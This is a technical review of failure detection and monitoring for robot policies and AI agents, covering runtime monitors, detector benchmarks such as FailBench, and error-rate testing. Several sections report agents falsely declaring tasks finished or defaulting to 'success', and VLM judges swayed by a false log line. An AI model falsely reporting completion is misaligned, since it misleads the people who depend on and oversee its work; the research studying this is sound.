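All of this assumes that later attempts resemble the ones used for calibration. A robot that is moved to a more cluttered table, or given the same instruction in different words, may produce different scores even when it does well. The 20% limit in the example then no longer holds, and the monitor may miss more failures.

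Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, measured the effect on a real robot arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions. They report F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right and has a maximum of 1. For the VLA π₀ with α = 0.10, SAFE scored 0.17. If every alarm was right, it caught about 9% of failures.

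Their remedy was to vary the conditions in advance by adding distracting objects to scenes and rewording instructions. They ran the policy again under these conditions and included the attempts in both training and calibration, which raised F1 to 0.30. Using the attempts only for training raised it to 0.45, so the gain in this case came from a better failure score, not a better threshold. With another VLA, π₀-FAST, SAFE's F1 started higher and rose from 0.63 to 0.69.

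The F1 scores for π₀ remain poor. Averaged over a range of thresholds, SAFE scored 0.41 and the full remedy 0.54, while an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because most attempts failed. Such an alarm would be useless, which shows a limitation of F1, but the comparison also shows that the monitors missed many failures. When the researchers tried to prepare for more kinds of change by adding further variations in simulation, such as lighting and table texture, results generally got worse. They also state that their method doesn't restore the formal limit on false alarms.

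Foresight uses a world model instead of the policy's activations. The world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out its planned movements. A second network takes the sequence of predictions and outputs a failure score. Zhang and colleagues compared Foresight with earlier monitors on three simulated benchmarks of increasing length. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each monitor, with SAFE in its recurrent version.

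| Benchmark | Average steps | FAIL-Detect | SAFE | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The researchers chose the α that gave each method its best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, so the figures for all three are probably somewhat optimistic. Foresight's advantage on the longest tasks is also smaller when measured by AUROC, at 0.76 against 0.72 for SAFE. Foresight is also slower, taking about 183 milliseconds to compute its predictions on a data-centre chip, but this happens only once per planned series of movements.

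Foresight doesn't read a policy's activations, so a monitor trained on one policy can be used with another, but on a real arm this worked in only one direction. A monitor trained on attempts by the VLA π₀.₅ reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on ACT, a smaller policy. One trained on ACT scored 0.52 on π₀.₅, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the policies handle mistakes differently. In a task with a toy lion and a banana, ACT may fail after missing the lion, while π₀.₅ may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. A monitor trained only on ACT has no examples of such a recovery and may classify it as a failure. An existing monitor can therefore become less accurate when a better policy is installed, and a developer who replaces the policy should collect new attempts before relying on that monitor.

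## When the robot itself declares the task finished

On many robots, the policy or agent doing the task also ends the attempt. If it stops or announces success when the goal is unmet, this is a false completion, meaning a false success that the robot itself declares.

### How an attempt ends

Agents built on a general VLM usually declare explicitly that a task is over. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six such agents control of a simulated two-armed robot through an on-screen panel. Two of the panel's buttons, "Done" and "Give up", end the run.

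A VLA can't declare a task finished unless its developers add an output for stopping. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) adds one that estimates the probability that the current step has ended. A program then has to turn this probability into a decision. *SEES* (2026) describes a system that retrains a VLA on the steps it fails most often. Its program ends a step once the probability has stayed at 0.95 or higher for three consecutive time steps.

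Many VLAs have no output for declaring a task finished. They simply stop moving, and a person or a timer has to determine that the attempt is over, although a robot that has stalled halfway looks much the same.

### Why many VLAs have no reliable stop signal

VLAs learn from demonstrations, which end when the person completes the task. Some developers also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that this leaves no training example in which the right action is to hold still, so the policy produces movements for any input.

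Researchers gave six trained vision-language-action models an empty instruction at the start of a task in a simulated kitchen. All six moved in every one of 200 episodes, and five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. A policy that has just finished its task is in a similar position, because its demonstrations end at that point. *World-Env* (2025) notes that policies often keep making redundant movements after placing an object. Simulated benchmarks can hide this problem, since many end the episode as soon as the checker returns success.

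Training a VLA on examples of holding still helps only partly. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned one on data in which 15% of the instructions were replaced with empty, neutral or random text and the correct response was to stay still. When given such text afterwards, the VLA never completed a task, but the model from only one of three training runs reliably kept the arm in place. The VLA also still moved when the instruction described something impossible.

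A dedicated stop output can have a different weakness. Its training labels typically come from the end of each demonstration. In *SEES*, for example, the target rises from 0 to 1 over a 32-frame window centred on the moment of completion. In successful demonstrations, the arm's usual final pose and the finished task always occur together, so the output may learn to recognise the pose rather than the finished task. It would then signal completion even when the arm reaches that pose with an empty gripper.

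### Joint readings and vision

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, study this kind of error in VLAs. They write *d*ₜ = 1 when the policy declares completion at time *t*, and *G*(*I*ₜ) = 1 when the camera images *I*ₜ show that the goal is met. A false completion is then

*d*ₜ = 1 and *G*(*I*ₜ) = 0.

The VLA π₀ has no stop output, so one study infers its declaration from its behaviour and treats it as finished when its movements no longer change much.

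The researchers attribute false completions to policies relying too heavily on proprioception. To test this, they made a real robot close its gripper too early while picking up a cup. The joint readings then matched a successful grasp, while the cameras showed the cup still on the table. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to where it was supposed to put the cup. When the researchers replaced the joint readings with zeros, it carried on in only 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33.

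Joint readings influenced what the robot did next, but the test measured whether the robot continued without the cup, not whether it later declared success. Removing the readings is a poor remedy because it cut success in ordinary trials from 70% to 40%.

ReViP keeps the joint readings and strengthens the visual information. A separate VLM, the observer, receives the instruction and an outside camera view once per planned series of movements. It describes the scene and the current stage of the task, for example that the robot is not holding the cream cheese. A small network converts the observer's internal representation of this description into two lists of numbers, γ and β, which adjust the VLA's own representation *P* of the images and instruction:

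*P*′ = *P* + α(γ ⊙ *P* + β).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry, and α is a learned strength. If α is zero, the observer has no effect.

The researchers built a benchmark of eight simulated tasks in which repeating the demonstrated movements is not enough. In five, the simulator forces the gripper open after a grasp, so the object falls. The policy gets 30 to 50 extra time steps to retrieve it. The table shows success rates.

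| Disturbance | Tasks | π₀ | ReViP, small observer | ReViP, large observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object falls | 5 | 37.6% | 62.4% | 65.2% |
| Two similar objects swap places | 2 | 15% | 37% | 39% |
| The object and its destination move | 1 | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| All tasks | 8 | 36% | 59% | 62% |

With α fixed at zero, the success rate on the falling-object tasks was 38.6%, close to π₀'s. The improvement therefore seems to come from the observer's information and not just from further training. On a real robot, π₀ succeeded in 7 of 20 trials with a dropped object, while ReViP succeeded in 15.

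However, the benchmark measures task success, not how often a policy falsely declares completion. A robot that notices the fallen object but runs out of time counts as a failure, just like one that stops with an empty gripper. The results therefore show that ReViP recovers from disturbances more often, but not how many false completions it prevents.

### Reaching the goal and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. Its framework, VIGIL, places an agent in a simulated house. The agent receives one first-person image per step and no information about whether its actions worked. It can move, look up or down, and act on an object by choosing a point in the image. To finish, it must submit a report, such as "success", "fail" or "open".

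Each episode receives two scores. *W* is 1 if the goal is met at the end. *B* is 1 only if the goal is met and the agent has submitted a report that matches the scene. The average of *W* − *B* is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly. The researchers tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes, divided equally among eight kinds of task. Some tasks only require finding an object, while others require opening a container and moving what is inside. The table shows five of the models.

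| Model | Goal met (*W*) | Goal met and correctly reported (*B*) | Most common error, as a share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | Wrong report, 24.6% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | Wrong report, 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report, 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | Wrong report, 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | Wrong report, 69.9% |

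Doubao and InternVL met the goal almost equally often, but their *B* scores differ by 19.7 percentage points. InternVL met the goal in 399 episodes but never submitted a report in 201 of them. In most of those 201, it kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps. A developer who measured only overall success might try to improve InternVL's navigation instead of fixing the larger problem, its failure to stop.

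An agent's reports can be unreliable even when the gap between *W* and *B* is small. Claude Sonnet 4 has a gap of only 4.1 points, yet its report was wrong in 69.9% of episodes. Most of these wrong reports came in episodes where the goal was not met, which count as zero in both scores and so add nothing to the gap.

For the ten models that the researchers analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress at all. The agent may have misjudged the scene or used "success" as a default way to end the episode, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

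Chen and colleagues also tested whether better execution would make the agents' reports more accurate. After each action, they told the agent whether its path was blocked and whether the object was out of reach, but not whether it had met the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's *W* rose by 13.9 points and its *B* by 13.0, so it correctly reported nearly all of its additional successes. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of wrong reports fell by 23 points, but its *B* rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it more often submitted no report.

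These tasks mostly involve moving through a house and selecting objects, so the error rates may not carry over to robot arms. Several of the models are also well behind current ones.

### Premature declarations by newer models

The agents in *ICLWorld* include newer models, and they had to control the arms and grippers themselves. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in similar shares of robot runs (26% and 27%), but GPT-6 Astra declared the task done in 24% of its failed runs and gave up in the rest, while Claude Opus 5.5 declared it done in 56%. The other four models did so in 26% to 56% of their failed runs.

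If every successful run also ended with the agent declaring the task finished, about 59% of GPT-6 Astra's declarations were correct, compared with about 40% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Two agents with nearly equal success rates can therefore differ considerably in how reliable their declarations are. An agent can also make a mistake by giving up on a task it could still have completed.

On easier tasks, false completions can be rare. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated arm on RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 tasks that require remembering earlier events. The model chose each gripper position and whether to open or close the gripper, with every earlier image still in its context. It succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%). In 25 of the 63 failures, the largest group, the model declared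 the task finished too early.

However, 23 of those 25 came from a single task, MoveCube, in which the robot has to move a cube to a target in the way a video demonstrates. The result depended strongly on the demonstrated method:

| Method in the video | Successes | Premature declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cube and place it | 21 of 21 | 0 |
| Push it with the closed gripper | 5 of 17 | 12 |
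| Push it with a stick | 1 of 12 | 11 |

For both kinds of pushing, the checker requires the gripper to be open at the end. In all 23 failures, the model's last gripper command was to close it. In one, the model described the cube as centred on the target and declared the task done while still holding the stick.

Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the specification, as with the unstated requirements that SimAudit found in other checkers. Someone who only wanted the cube moved might accept the result, but not someone whose robot needed an empty gripper for its next step. If all 23 attempts counted as successes, the success rate would be 95% and only two premature declarations would remain. The 95% is an upper limit because Jedlicki and colleagues do not report whether the cube was on the target each time.

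The simulator's checker determined when an attempt had succeeded, so the 737 successes don't show that the model would have recognised by itself that the task was complete. The experiment is better evidence about stopping too early than about failing to stop.

### Echo: stop and failure signals in each chunk of actions

A stop output alone can't distinguish success from an unrecoverable failure. In *Echo*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore train a VLA to produce two signals along with its movements: a stop signal that indicates whether the attempt should end, and a failure signal that indicates whether something has gone wrong.

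The VLA plans actions in chunks of 60. Echo adds a stop value and a failure value to each action. At run time, a program averages each value over the chunk and compares the average with a threshold of 0.5. If the average stop value is low, the robot continues. If it is high, the attempt has ended, and the average failure value indicates whether it succeeded (low) or failed (high). A high failure average with a low stop average indicates a mistake that the robot may still be able to correct.

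The labels come mostly from where recordings end, so nobody has to mark progress frame by frame. A 60-action chunk that starts 45 actions before the end of a recording has 15 positions left over. The program fills these positions by repeating the last action, and trains the signals on them to indicate what the ending meant.

| Recording | Stop signal after the end | Failure signal |
|---|---|---|
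| Successful demonstration | 1 | 0 |
| Attempt that ended in failure | 1 | 1 after the end |
| Attempt that a person interrupted to correct | 0 | 1 after the end |
| The person's correction | No label | Falls from 1 to 0 during the correction |

The VLA learns movements only from the successes and corrections, so it doesn't imitate the failures.

The signals also influence the robot's movements. The VLA starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a chunk of actions. Echo finishes refining the signals halfway through, so the later steps can use them to adjust the actions. When the researchers fixed the failure signal at 1 and the stop signal at 0 during a flower-inserting task, the arm repeatedly moved upwards, as in its recovery training. With both signals at 0, it continued the task.

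The researchers trained π₀.₅ on the same successes and corrections as Echo, then compared the two in 30 trials per task on a real robot. The score, from 0 to 10, mainly reflects task success, with deductions for errors such as an empty grasp. An outcome counts as recognised if Echo identifies it within three seconds.

| Task | Score, π₀.₅ | Score, Echo | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
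|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a flower in a vase | 5.67 | 8.33 | 24 of 25 | 5 of 5 |
| Turn a knob to release a toy capsule | 8.40 | 8.57 | 30 of 30 | No failures |
| Put a pen in a holder | 6.87 | 8.60 | 27 of 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Push a skewer into a fruit | 4.33 | 5.33 | 15 of 16 | 13 of 14 |
| Open a drawer | 5.40 | 7.90 | 27 of 30 | No failures |

Echo recognised 20 of 21 failures, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for its recognition rate runs from about 77% to 99%. Most of the failures also came from one task. The score improved most in unfamiliar conditions. With the flower in positions absent from the training data, it rose from 2.00 to 8.00, while in familiar positions it fell slightly, from 9.33 to 8.67. In simulation, the success rate rose only from 32.7% to 34.8%, with 4,500 trials behind each figure.

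The signals often arrive late. When Liu and colleagues allowed one second instead of three, the recognition score (out of 100) fell from 100 to 27 for the capsule task and from 97 to 63 for the flower task. The delay hardly matters once the flower is in its vase, but it would matter for a robot pouring coffee.

### Self-report or an outside judge

A policy has information that an outside camera lacks. For example, if it is about to reach for the object again, its activations may reflect this before the arm moves. Monitors that read a policy's activations also use this information.

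*SEES* compares the two sources on 243 attempts at single steps in a simulated kitchen. The stop output had a false-success rate of 3.3%, compared with 17.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B, a general VLM that received three current camera views and the instruction. The stop output's timing was off by 11 control steps on average and the VLM's by 113. The stop output had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on robot demonstrations, while the VLM had no such training and received no earlier images. The attempts also came from only two long tasks.

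An outside judge does better when it is trained on the task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the Robometer scoring model on recordings of the flower task, and it then classified 27 of 30 outcomes correctly, compared with 29 for Echo.

When a policy judges its own success, its perception errors also affect that judgment. If it misclassifies an empty gripper as full, the same error can cause both the failed placement and the report of success. An outside judge that doesn't receive the robot's joint readings can't be misled by them, though it may share other weaknesses, such as a blocked camera view.

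The benefit of checking the robot's stop output with a VLM therefore depends on how often both are wrong together. With the false-success rates from *SEES*, requiring both to agree would accept about 0.6% of failures as successes if their errors were independent. If the VLM erred every time the stop output did, the rate would stay at 3.3%, the same as for the stop output alone. *SEES* doesn't report how often both were wrong together. Requiring agreement would also reject more genuine successes.

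A sensible arrangement is to wait until the policy signals that it has finished, then use a separate detector to check whether the goal is met. This uses the policy's better timing without relying on its perception alone. A policy that never signals completion would still need a time limit.

An agent can also commit to a definition of success before it acts. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner in which a language model first translates the instruction into a formal goal, such as two boxes being on a rack. The planner then looks for a plan that satisfies it. In 120 experiments, success rates were 10% higher than when the language model had to judge at every step whether to stop. A person can also inspect the goal before the robot moves. However, some instructions are hard to express formally. For example, "Stock two boxes onto the rack" may allow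 many different pairs of boxes, and the formal goal has to list them all.

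## Measuring how often the detector is wrong

A published accuracy figure describes how a detector performed on its developers' test recordings. RoboJev's balanced accuracy, for example, was 17 points lower on unfamiliar robots than on the familiar one. Anyone who installs a detector on a new robot therefore has to measure the detector's errors again.

### A test on the robot's own attempts

A test could run as follows:

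1. Collect attempts from the robot, tasks and cameras that the detector will serve, made by the policy that the robot will use.
2. Have a person label each attempt as a success, a failure or unclear, according to the written specification. The person should inspect the scene itself where possible, and shouldn't know the detector's verdict.
3. Have a second person label a sample of the same attempts, to find out how often people disagree.
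4. Choose the prompt, the number of frames and the threshold using other attempts, then leave them unchanged.
5. Run the detector on the labeled attempts and count false successes and false failures separately.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the policy, the cameras or the detector.

The detector is scored against human labels, but people disagree too. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which three people judged 30 generated simulated tasks. One passed 80% of them, another 63% and the third 41%. The developer should also report how many attempts were unclear, because leaving out those attempts makes the test easier than the robot's real work.

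The prompt has to stay fixed because small changes in wording can reverse a verdict. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-5.1 scored recordings under several phrasings of the same instruction. When the phrasings differed only in word choice, its verdict on the same recording changed between success and failure in 15.3% of cases. When one phrasing described the action and the other described the goal, the verdict changed in 30.0% of cases.

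Text from the robot's log can have a similar effect. In another experiment, researchers showed VLMs clips of a robot losing progress and added one log line falsely reporting progress. The VLMs switched from correct to wrong verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than with a neutral line. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. If an orchestrator will pass such text to the detector, the test should include it.

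### Why plain accuracy misleads

The false-success rate is the share of failed attempts that the detector calls successes. The false-failure rate is the share of successful attempts that it calls failures. Balanced accuracy equals 100% minus the average of these two rates.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, depends heavily on how often the robot succeeds. The table compares three imaginary detectors on 1,000 attempts, of which 900 succeed and 100 fail.

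| Detector | False-success rate | False-failure rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "success" | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Lenient | 60% | 2% | 92% | 69% |
| Equally good at both | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The lenient detector has the highest plain accuracy, but it labels 60 of the 100 failures as successes. A detector that doesn't use the images at all has the same plain accuracy as the one that catches 90 of the failures.

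The same problem arises when most attempts in a test set are failures. RoboFAC, a VLM fine-tuned to detect failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set of 960 failures and 244 successes. *FailBench* points out that always answering "failure" would have scored 79.7% on that set. On a balanced sample of 60 recordings from the same source, RoboFAC labeled all 30 failures correctly, but it also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

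The chance that a "success" verdict is wrong depends on how often the robot succeeds, as well as on the two error rates. For the detector that is equally good at recognizing successes and failures, about 1% of success verdicts are wrong if the robot succeeds in 90% of its attempts, but half are wrong if it succeeds in only 10%. Even a low error rate can add up over a task with many steps.

### How many attempts a test needs

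An observed rate is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson method calculates one directly from the observed rate and the number of attempts. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of observing a rate at least this high, and the upper end is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of observing one at least this low.

The table applies the method to a detector that catches 90% of the failures in tests of different sizes.

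| Failures in the test | Failures caught | 95% interval for the share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 30 | 27 | 73% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% |

If a detector is tested on 20 or 30 failures, its true miss rate could be almost zero or more than a quarter. NVIDIA, which developed the simulated robot benchmark RoboLab, gives a similar example for policies. An observed success rate of 90% has an uncertainty interval of 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 attempts and 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030.

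The false-success rate depends only on the failures in the test, and a good policy produces few of them. If a robot succeeds nine times in ten, 30 attempts contain about three failures. A detector that catches all three could still have a true false-success rate as high as 71%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the detector would have to judge 72 failures without a mistake, which would take about 720 attempts on this robot. The developer can reduce the number of new attempts by adding failures from the robot's logs. This doesn't distort either error rate as long as the detector's verdicts don't influence which failures are chosen.

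Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that had to build its own success detector for a simulated placement task. The agent calibrated the detector on only 16 attempts. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong.

Such intervals also assume that the attempts are independent. A hundred attempts from one afternoon share the same lighting, camera position and objects, so they provide less evidence than a hundred independent attempts would. Chen notes that RoboJev's intervals account for chance variation among the recorded attempts, but not for how results might change in a new laboratory. Spreading the attempts over several days and scenes helps, and so does reporting the number of sessions.

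### Testing on the failures that remain

A detector that judges finished attempts can miss a larger share of failures after the policy improves, as can a monitor that watches the robot while it works. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated arm that puts a cube in a tray. A VLM judges the final image from a low front camera. The attempt fails if the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray floor.

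The picture shows the gap under the cube only if the cube is higher than the tray's 2 cm rim. The VLM accepted none of the 160 failures above the rim as successes, but it accepted 148 of the 160 below it. The camera angle mattered just as much. When the VLM judged the same below-rim failures from other angles, it accepted none from overhead, 16 from the side and all 160 from an oblique view.

The researchers then trained the policy only on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes, so the VLM's verdicts did not affect training. The table compares the policy before and after this training.

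| Measure | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended with the cube still held and the VLM accepting it | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of such held-cube failures that the VLM accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |

Training made the robot safer to rely on overall, since undetected failures of this kind became rarer. But the detector missed a larger share of the failures that still occurred, because more of them were below the rim. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting misses both per attempt and per failure, along with the counts used to calculate each rate.

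The size of the effect is specific to this setting because the policy was a simple scripted controller that used the same range of heights for releasing and holding the cube. Learning to release lower therefore probably also lowered the cubes it failed to release. A learned policy might not link the two heights, but the finding is still a good reason to draw test attempts from the current policy. Training a policy against the detector's outputs causes further errors.

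### FailBench: 13 detectors on 14 sources

Before *FailBench*, most tests of failure detectors used recordings from a single project, with one kind of robot and one definition of failure. *FailBench*, which appeared in September 2026, combines 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded.

About 75% of the failures happened while a policy or a person was trying to complete the task. Most of the others are mistakes people made on purpose or failures constructed from recordings of successes. The researchers used each source's own labels, but inspected about a quarter of the recordings and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous.

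The evaluation covered six general VLMs, two models trained for general robot work and five detectors fine-tuned to recognise robot failures. Each received the instruction and the recording, and classified the attempt as a success or a failure. The main score is the average balanced accuracy over 13 of the 14 sources. The other source is excluded because it contains only failures.

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, which means it was wrong in about one of every four judgments. Gemma-4-31B followed at 0.75. Gemini's score ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source, so a developer who tested it on only one source could have measured an error rate as low as 10% or as high as 40%.

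The hardest source was contact-rich assembly, in which a person guides a robot arm through tasks such as inserting and twisting parts on a standard test board. No detector scored above 0.60, and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing. With 124 attempts, each score has a margin of error of up to 0.09, so the best detector's true score might be somewhat above 0.60, but the detector is very unlikely to be reliable.

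The researchers suggest that detectors do well when the outcome can be judged by which object moved, and poorly when it depends on physical contact. This fits the assembly result and what is known about how well images show contact. However, the researchers based this on looking through examples, and did not sort the benchmark's failures by type and compare the scores.

All five fine-tuned detectors scored lower than the general models from which their developers had built them.

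| Fine-tuned detector | Its balanced accuracy | Its base model's |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The differences for Guardian and FailSense are negligible. However, two of the 13 sources came from Guardian's developers, and Guardian did much better than its base model on both. On the other 11, it scored lower than its base model (0.596 against 0.639). Its scores on its developers' sources nearly match the published figures, which suggests that the benchmark tested it fairly.

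As with RoboJev, the benefits of fine-tuning seem to stay with the robots and scenes in the training data.

### The lean towards "success"

When the images leave the outcome unclear, VLMs often answer "success". *FailBench* reports this pattern in the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B. In one recording of a failed stacking task, the reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another, the reasoning raised the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its edge, but the model answered "success" without resolving it. In a third, the model accepted one camera's view, in which some grapes looked as if they were between the gripper's fingers, although two other cameras showed them still on the table.

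The researchers read only a small share of the errors, mostly from this one model, and describe the inspection as informal. Counts from other work support the pattern. Li and colleagues report that a VLM used with the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 judged 61 of 101 failed runs to be successes. In a robot system called Thea, a model that checked the result after each manipulation was right at 84 of 90 checkpoints (93.3%), and all six errors were false successes.

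Not every detector leans this way. RoboFAC and ViFailback answered "failure" almost regardless of the recording, and RoboJev tended to score successes too low on unfamiliar robots. A developer can't assume which way a detector will err, and so has to measure both error rates.

Changing the prompt can reduce one kind of error, but often increases the other. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, a VLM had a false-success rate of 26.1% on clips of a robot picking up and placing a can. After the researchers optimised the instruction on three demonstrations, the rate on those clips fell to zero, but the VLM then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

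Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so longer reasoning isn't a sign of a more reliable verdict either. Too little reasoning on hard cases therefore doesn't explain the errors. Difficult recordings may lead to longer answers, so this comparison doesn't show whether more reasoning about the same attempt would help.

### Voting and cropping

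In *FailBench*, a majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. The overall gain was small even though the detectors mostly made different mistakes. For an average pair, both were wrong on only 28% of the attempts that at least one misjudged. But a vote corrects one detector's mistake only when the other two are both right about that attempt.

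Cropping the images helped about as much. A model first received four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and drew a rectangle around the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. A program then cropped the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle and left those from moving cameras whole. When Gemini 3 Flash both drew the rectangle and judged success, balanced accuracy rose by about 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797.

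The crop corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain was largest where the outcome depended on a small object in a wide scene, reaching 10.7 points on one of the simulated sources. The score fell by 4 points or more on two of the real sources, and on contact-rich assembly it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

In another test with Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cutting it away, while enlarging the crop to the original image size reduced the gain. The benefit seems to come from removing distractions, not from showing more detail. A developer whose camera covers a whole table could easily try this, but should test it on that robot before relying on it.

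### What FailBench leaves out, and newer models

*FailBench* includes only tabletop arms with two-fingered grippers. It gives detectors only images and the instruction, although four of its sources also recorded forces or sound, which might have helped detectors judge contact.

The panel also lacks the newest models; GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. The closest test of late-2026 models is Chen's comparison of RoboJev with commercial models. Its recordings of the familiar robot and of unseen robots come from two projects that *FailBench* also uses, though the selection differs. The table gives the commercial models' balanced accuracy when given four frames.

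| Model | ArmnetBench (one kind of low-cost arm) | Robometer (several robots and laboratories) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% on its ArmnetBench recordings and 83% on its Robometer recordings. The newer models therefore look much better on one project and slightly worse on the other, but the different selections of recordings could explain part of both gaps. RoboJev's untuned base model scored 87.7% on Chen's ArmnetBench recordings, so Chen's selection may be easier. The newer models can probably judge simple tabletop tasks well, but they still make many mistakes across unfamiliar laboratories. Neither set focuses on contact-rich assembly, so these scores don't show whether newer models have improved at it.

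Guan and colleagues found a more specific weakness. They asked several commercial models whether a simulated robot had placed its cube correctly and, separately, whether the gripper was still holding the cube, which would mean failure. After controlling for the models' answers to other questions about the scene, they found that GPT-6 Astra's and Claude Fable 5.1's verdicts on the placement barely depended on their answers about the gripper. Claude Opus 5.5 was more likely to reject an attempt when it reported that the gripper was holding the cube. All of these models ran at low reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have strengthened the link between the two answers.

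### Nine things to report

Wan and colleagues propose nine measures that would let readers compare detectors across papers. Six apply to any detector whose verdicts select or rank attempts:

1. **Number of attempts.** Give the count of independent attempts behind every rate, so that readers can calculate an interval.
2. **Both kinds of error.** Give false successes and false failures separately, with the number of labels behind each.
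3. **Source of the attempts.** State whether a person, a script or the policy under test controlled the robot. One detector's accuracy differed by eight points between real recordings and videos that a world model had generated of the same tasks.
4. **Agreement with people.** Report how often the detector agrees with human labels, and how often two people agree with each other.
5. **Calibration.** Group attempts by the detector's stated probability and compare it with the share that succeeded. Of the attempts scored around 80%, about 80% should be successes.
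6. **Transfer to another robot.** Report how much the error rate rises on a robot that was absent from the training data.

The other three apply when a policy trains on the verdicts or when a verdict decides whether a moving robot may continue:

7. **Confirmed improvement.** Score the policy before and after training with the detector that it trained on, and again with detectors that it never trained on. If the first score rises by 20 points and the second by 5, the independent detectors confirm a quarter of the gain.
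8. **Change in error during training.** Have people label attempts from the start and the end of training in the same way, and compare the detector's error rates.
9. **Deliberate search for mistakes.** Look systematically for failed attempts that the detector accepts, and report what the search found.

Chen's report on RoboJev covers much of the first group, including counts, calibration and results on unseen robots. It summarises the two error rates as balanced accuracy, but Chen has published the individual predictions, so readers can calculate each rate themselves. Only one person labeled the public recordings, so nobody knows how often a second labeler would have disagreed. Chen has not yet measured how RoboJev performs as a training signal, so the last three items remain unanswered.

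## Choosing between finishing, retrying, looking again and stopping

A developer can use a detector's measured error rates to work out how likely a verdict is to be right. Whether that likelihood is high enough depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### The acceptance rule

Suppose a robot has to put a charger in a box and then tape the box shut. If it mistakes a failed placement for a success, it seals an empty box, which someone then has to find, open and repack. Mistaking a success for a failure only wastes some time, because the robot takes the charger out and places it again.

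Let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeded, *A* the cost of accepting a failure and *R* the cost of rejecting a success. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *pR*. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 0.5. If sealing an empty box is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary repeat, *A* = 50, *R* = 1 and the bar is 50/51, or 0.980. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) explains that factories can use the same rule to approve a production process, by limiting the probability of failure to *R*/(*A* + *R*).

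The threshold for declaring success can also be very low. Gao and colleagues set it at 0.05 for drops into a bin, where the robot cannot remove an extra cube. That value fits the rule if a false failure is 19 times as bad as a false success.

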